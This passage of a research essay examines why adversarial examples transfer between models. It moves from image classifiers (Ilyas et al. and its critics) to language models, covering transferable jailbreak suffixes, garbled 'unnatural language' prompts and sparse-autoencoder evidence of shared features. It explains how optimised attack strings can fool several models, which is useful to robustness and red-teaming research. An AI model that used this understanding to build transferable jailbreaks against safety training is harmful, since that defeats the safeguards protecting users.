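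*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that classifiers use any pattern that helps them predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. Suppose a faint pattern has a strength of +0.1 in photos of cats and −0.1 in photos of dogs. The pattern predicts the label well, but lowering its strength by 0.2 in a cat photo turns it into evidence for a dog. If two classifiers have both learned the pattern, the same change fools both.

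In their terms, a feature is a function f that gives each image x a number. With two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful and non-robust if

average of y × f(x) is above zero on ordinary images

average of y × f(x + δ) is below zero when an attacker makes the worst small change δ to each image

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photo slightly so that a standard classifier would put it in a chosen category, then relabelled the photo with that category. To a person, the resulting set looks like ordinary photos with the wrong labels. They trained new classifiers on this set and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photos.

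| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, new category determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because, if every altered cat photo has the label "dog", a classifier that learns to recognise whiskers will call real cats dogs. To do well on real photos, it has to learn from the faint changes instead.

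Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on photos altered using one classifier, a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from these photos were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after normal training. Five architectures are a small sample, but we would expect this result if adversarial examples transfer because models share features.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that altering a photo towards a random category can add faint traces of ordinary visible features, and estimated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that the version with fixed categories controls for this, because there the visible features favour the wrong answer.

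A second objection is that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered photos to fool one classifier but not ten others. The photos fooled the intended classifier 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for standard attacks. A new classifier trained on these photos scored 2.5% on correctly labelled photos, against 23.7% with standard attacks. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that the link between transfer and shared features is stronger because classifiers also learned nothing useful from the examples that don't transfer. That seems right, but Nakkiran's result also shows how much transfer depends on the method used to find the examples.

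Nakkiran's criticism of the definition matters more for language models. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all natural data. The data therefore can't determine which of the two a classifier learns, which is the non-identifiability problem again. Two classifiers will learn the same non-robust features only if their inductive biases also favour the same ones. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

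People can sometimes see these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of the images.

### Whether language models share fragile features

If the same thing happens with text, models would agree on nonsense because of what they learned from ordinary text. Models learn which fragments predict what comes next because this lowers their loss. A search then combines several of these fragments into a string nobody would write, and other models that have learned the same fragments respond to it in the same way. The agreement bound still wouldn't cover the string, but there would be a reason to expect models to agree on it.

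This would explain how overlapping training text leads to transfer even if the models don't agree on every prompt. They should agree less on strings that contain no useful fragments. The experiments with random tokens, where a model's preferences depended on its starting parameters, are consistent with this prediction.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the image experiments with text. Duan and colleagues searched for garbled versions of short passages that Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B could both translate back into the original. Each search began with the passage's own words, shuffled and mixed with extra symbols. They then gave the garbled versions to five other models and asked questions about them in plain English.

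| Passages | Original text | Shuffled words and symbols | Garbled text after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about things that don't exist | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Easy arithmetic problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The shuffled version contains all the original words, so the words alone don't explain the final scores. The search made the passages clearer even to models it hadn't used, but it may have done so by improving the word order or adding related words, which are ordinary reading clues. When Duan and colleagues excluded the original words from the search, performance was significantly worse.

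The pretrained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had no chat training. After seeing eight ordinary examples, they solved 38% and 42% of the garbled arithmetic problems, compared with 71% and 87% of the originals. This result is more relevant to the loss argument than any jailbreak, because safety training can't have produced it.

In another experiment, Duan and colleagues trained models on 1,000 pairs of garbled instructions and normal answers. On one set of benchmarks, Llama 3 70B scored 74.8% after this training, compared with 76.0% after training on readable instructions and 62.7% when random tokens replaced the instructions. Gemma 2 9B scored only 2.3 points higher after training with garbled instructions than after training with none, so it must have learned mostly from the answers.

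This is weaker evidence than the image experiment because the garbled instructions still contain words that point to the right answer. Goh's objection applies, and there is no version with fixed wrong categories to answer it. A closer copy of the image experiment would use strings whose readable words suggest one topic, such as cooking, but that make the source model write about another, such as gardening. Researchers could train a new model to label these strings "gardening", do the same for other topics, and test it on ordinary prompts. If it labelled those prompts correctly, it would have learned from something other than the readable words.

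*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a possible sign of shared features inside models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Suffixes found on different source models activated overlapping sets of features. The average overlap was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random text. Suffixes from the same model family overlapped more than suffixes from different families.

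Strings produced by the same kind of search may also resemble one another superficially, for example by containing code fragments and stray punctuation. Comparing them with suffixes optimised for a harmless purpose would show whether the shared features are related to refusals. We would also need to know whether these features help predict ordinary text, since Ilyas and colleagues' explanation depends on that.

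Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks mostly don't transfer between vision-language models. This is a problem for the explanation that models trained on similar pictures share fragile features. If they did, the jailbreaks should transfer, especially between models with the same vision encoder. One possible reason they don't is that a jailbreak image has to make a model begin a particular kind of reply, which may depend much more on the details of each model than changing a classifier's label does.
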